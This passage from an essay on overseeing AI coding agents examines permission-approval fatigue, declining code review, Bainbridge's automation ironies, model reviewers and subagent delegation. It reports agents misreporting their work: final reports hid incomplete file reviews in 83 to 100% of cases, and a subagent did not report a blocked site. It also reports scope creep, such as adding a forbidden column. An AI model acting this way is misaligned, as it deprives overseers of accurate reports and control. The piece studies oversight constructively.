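In manual mode, Claude Code asks for the user's permission before many actions. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. Anthropic tested this more directly by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replacing one request partway through with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check by a separate model blocked 89% of the same commands.

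The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The check looks mainly for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Adding a database column is none of these, so the check might well allow it.

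In a survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver.

### Review capacity

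Reviewing finished code takes longer than approving a command, and agents produce a lot of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The company reached that goal in ten months. Each reviewer then handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviews covered more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

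The company did not have to undo or repair a larger share of changes afterwards, which is fair evidence that reduced human review did no obvious damage. But developers undo or repair a change only when somebody notices a problem, and an export that lists the wrong invoices could go unnoticed until the end of the tax year.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites figures from the analytics company Faros AI that show a steeper effect. From each organisation's period of lowest AI use to its period of highest use, the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%.

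Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. The researchers think habit explains this best, but they had no measure of code quality, and the agents may have improved.

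Two other studies of public repositories together suggest that agents' work now gets reviewed more often but less thoroughly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review dropped from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for human work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026 the rate of comments on AI-assisted pull requests had fallen to 36% of its level in early 2024. The rate on pull requests without detectable AI use had fallen to 46%, so much of the decline has little to do with who wrote the code.

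### Monitoring work one no longer does

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem decades before coding agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants where computers had taken over from human operators, who stayed on to watch for faults. Three of the arguments apply here:

- Even a highly motivated person cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour.
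- Operators lose skills they no longer use. They also lose track of the current state of the plant, which manual operators used to learn by arriving early for their shift.
- The company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well.

The limit on attention applies more to permission requests than to code review, because a code reviewer can read a change at their own pace and take breaks. The loss of knowledge affects both. A developer who wrote none of the invoice export will find it harder to tell whether an odd piece of code is a mistake.

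Plants made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A manager who has to tick off R1 to R4 every Friday may be just as inattentive.

### Where to spend attention

Bainbridge concluded that a person can check a computer's decisions only at a higher level, by asking whether they are acceptable. Supporters of written requirements can use this conclusion to reply that the company does not need to watch hundreds of commands if it reads four requirements, works through ten sample invoices and decides on perhaps two proposed changes to the baseline.

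People do seem to engage more at this level. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its permission requests, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company about how AI had changed their reviewing. Of those who answered, 71% said they now focused more on things like intent and design, and 14% disagreed. But developers who used AI to help with reviews found it no easier to keep up with the volume. They also complained of colleagues who took little responsibility for AI-written changes. The reviewer of such a change may be the first person to think about the code.

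I expect the reply to work for R1 and R2, where a sample file or a test account settles the matter. It works less well for the e-mail feature, which violates no acceptance criterion and changes no requirement. Whoever reads the proposed baseline changes therefore also needs a short list of orphan changes and actions outside the code, and this list must come from the logs.

### Models as reviewers

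An independent model can review every change without a backlog, but independence alone doesn't make its judgments accurate. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to assess finished code, the models were right only 53% of the time.

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tried to improve results by organising disagreement between agents. One agent writes the code, a reviewer examines it, and a critic challenges the review. The code stays frozen until the reviewer and critic agree. The first agent then edits it, and the cycle starts again. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

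| Method | Agents | Programming problems solved (of 105) | Real bug reports resolved (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 71.6% |
| The author reviews its own code | 1 | 77% | not tested |
| One separate reviewer | 2 | 77% | not tested |
| Three reviewers and a judge | 5 | 82% | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 75.2% |

A single reviewer made no difference on the programming problems, whether or not it was separate from the author. Using the reviewer and critic together did help, but took about 4.5 times as much text. The gain on bug reports was only 18 tasks, and some of that may be luck.

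Two models can also agree without good reason. In one case, the critic pointed out a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. The first version of their method scored lowest of the four methods tested on a benchmark that compares models' review comments with those of human reviewers. The method scored highest once they required the agents to back up disputed points with code, but they had written that rule after studying failures on the same benchmark.

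Another case shows how review can cause scope creep. The task was to add one option to a function that writes tables in astropy, a software library for astronomers. Without review, the agent solved it with a 24-line change. In the reviewed run, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the matching read function separately, and the critic did not reject the question as outside the request. The agent then added a new read function and removed an existing setting, and its 32-line change failed the hidden tests.

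A reviewer of the invoice export could reasonably ask how the program avoids sending an invoice twice, and the agent might respond by adding the forbidden column. Giving the reviewer the original request protects it from a misleading summary, but the reviewer also needs an instruction to check its own suggestions against that request. Qiu and Gill propose a critic that does this check.

Models do better at the narrower task of comparing a report with the log. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that goes through a report claim by claim. It found 87.0% of the false or unsupported claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were in fact false or unsupported. When the same model was given only a one-sentence request to look for such claims, it found 59.7%. The researchers wrote the labels used to score the checker, so an outside test would be valuable. A report can also match the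 log even when the work it describes isn't what the principal wanted.

### Passing work from agent to agent

On larger projects, a lead agent often gives parts of the work to subagents. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent in Claude Code starts fresh, while a "fork" inherits the lead agent's full context. An ordinary subagent therefore learns about R3 only if the lead agent includes it in the brief or the harness loads a file that contains it. Subagents can delegate further, up to three layers deep.

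Small losses add up over several layers. If each brief had a 90% chance of including R3, the rule would reach the third layer 73% of the time (0.9³). The handbook sensibly recommends that a brief state the exact question, the permitted files and actions, the success criteria and when to stop, but its list omits the principal's own words.

Subagents also waste work when their briefs lack detail. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a paper on research agents, found that subagents given only a simple instruction tended to search aimlessly or investigate facts the lead agent had already confirmed.

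A test in *Harness as a Language* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for passing on the full request. Agents had to answer exam questions about fictional protocols from lectures they had received earlier. In one system, each agent copied its instructions into the brief for the next. After dozens of delegations, two of the instructions had disappeared, and the last agent never searched for the lectures. In the other system, each agent passed on a reference to the complete history, and the last one found the right lectures and answered correctly. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the test illustrates how the original wording can help but doesn't measure how much.

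Information also gets lost on the way back from a subagent to the lead agent. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a lead agent that asked a subagent for figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, the subagent did not report this, and the lead agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Telling subagents to report such failures brought only limited gains.

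Smyth and colleagues tested delegation in a further 1,200 file reviews, requiring subagents in half and forbidding them in the rest. Agents were more likely to open every file when they used subagents, but their reports were no more honest. When a review with subagents was still incomplete, agents failed to disclose the gap in the final report in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

In the invoice project, the harness could copy R1 to R4 from the protected file into every brief, so that no agent has to. It could also return each subagent's log along with its answer. The lead agent could then discover that a subagent had added a column, even if the subagent's report left it out.
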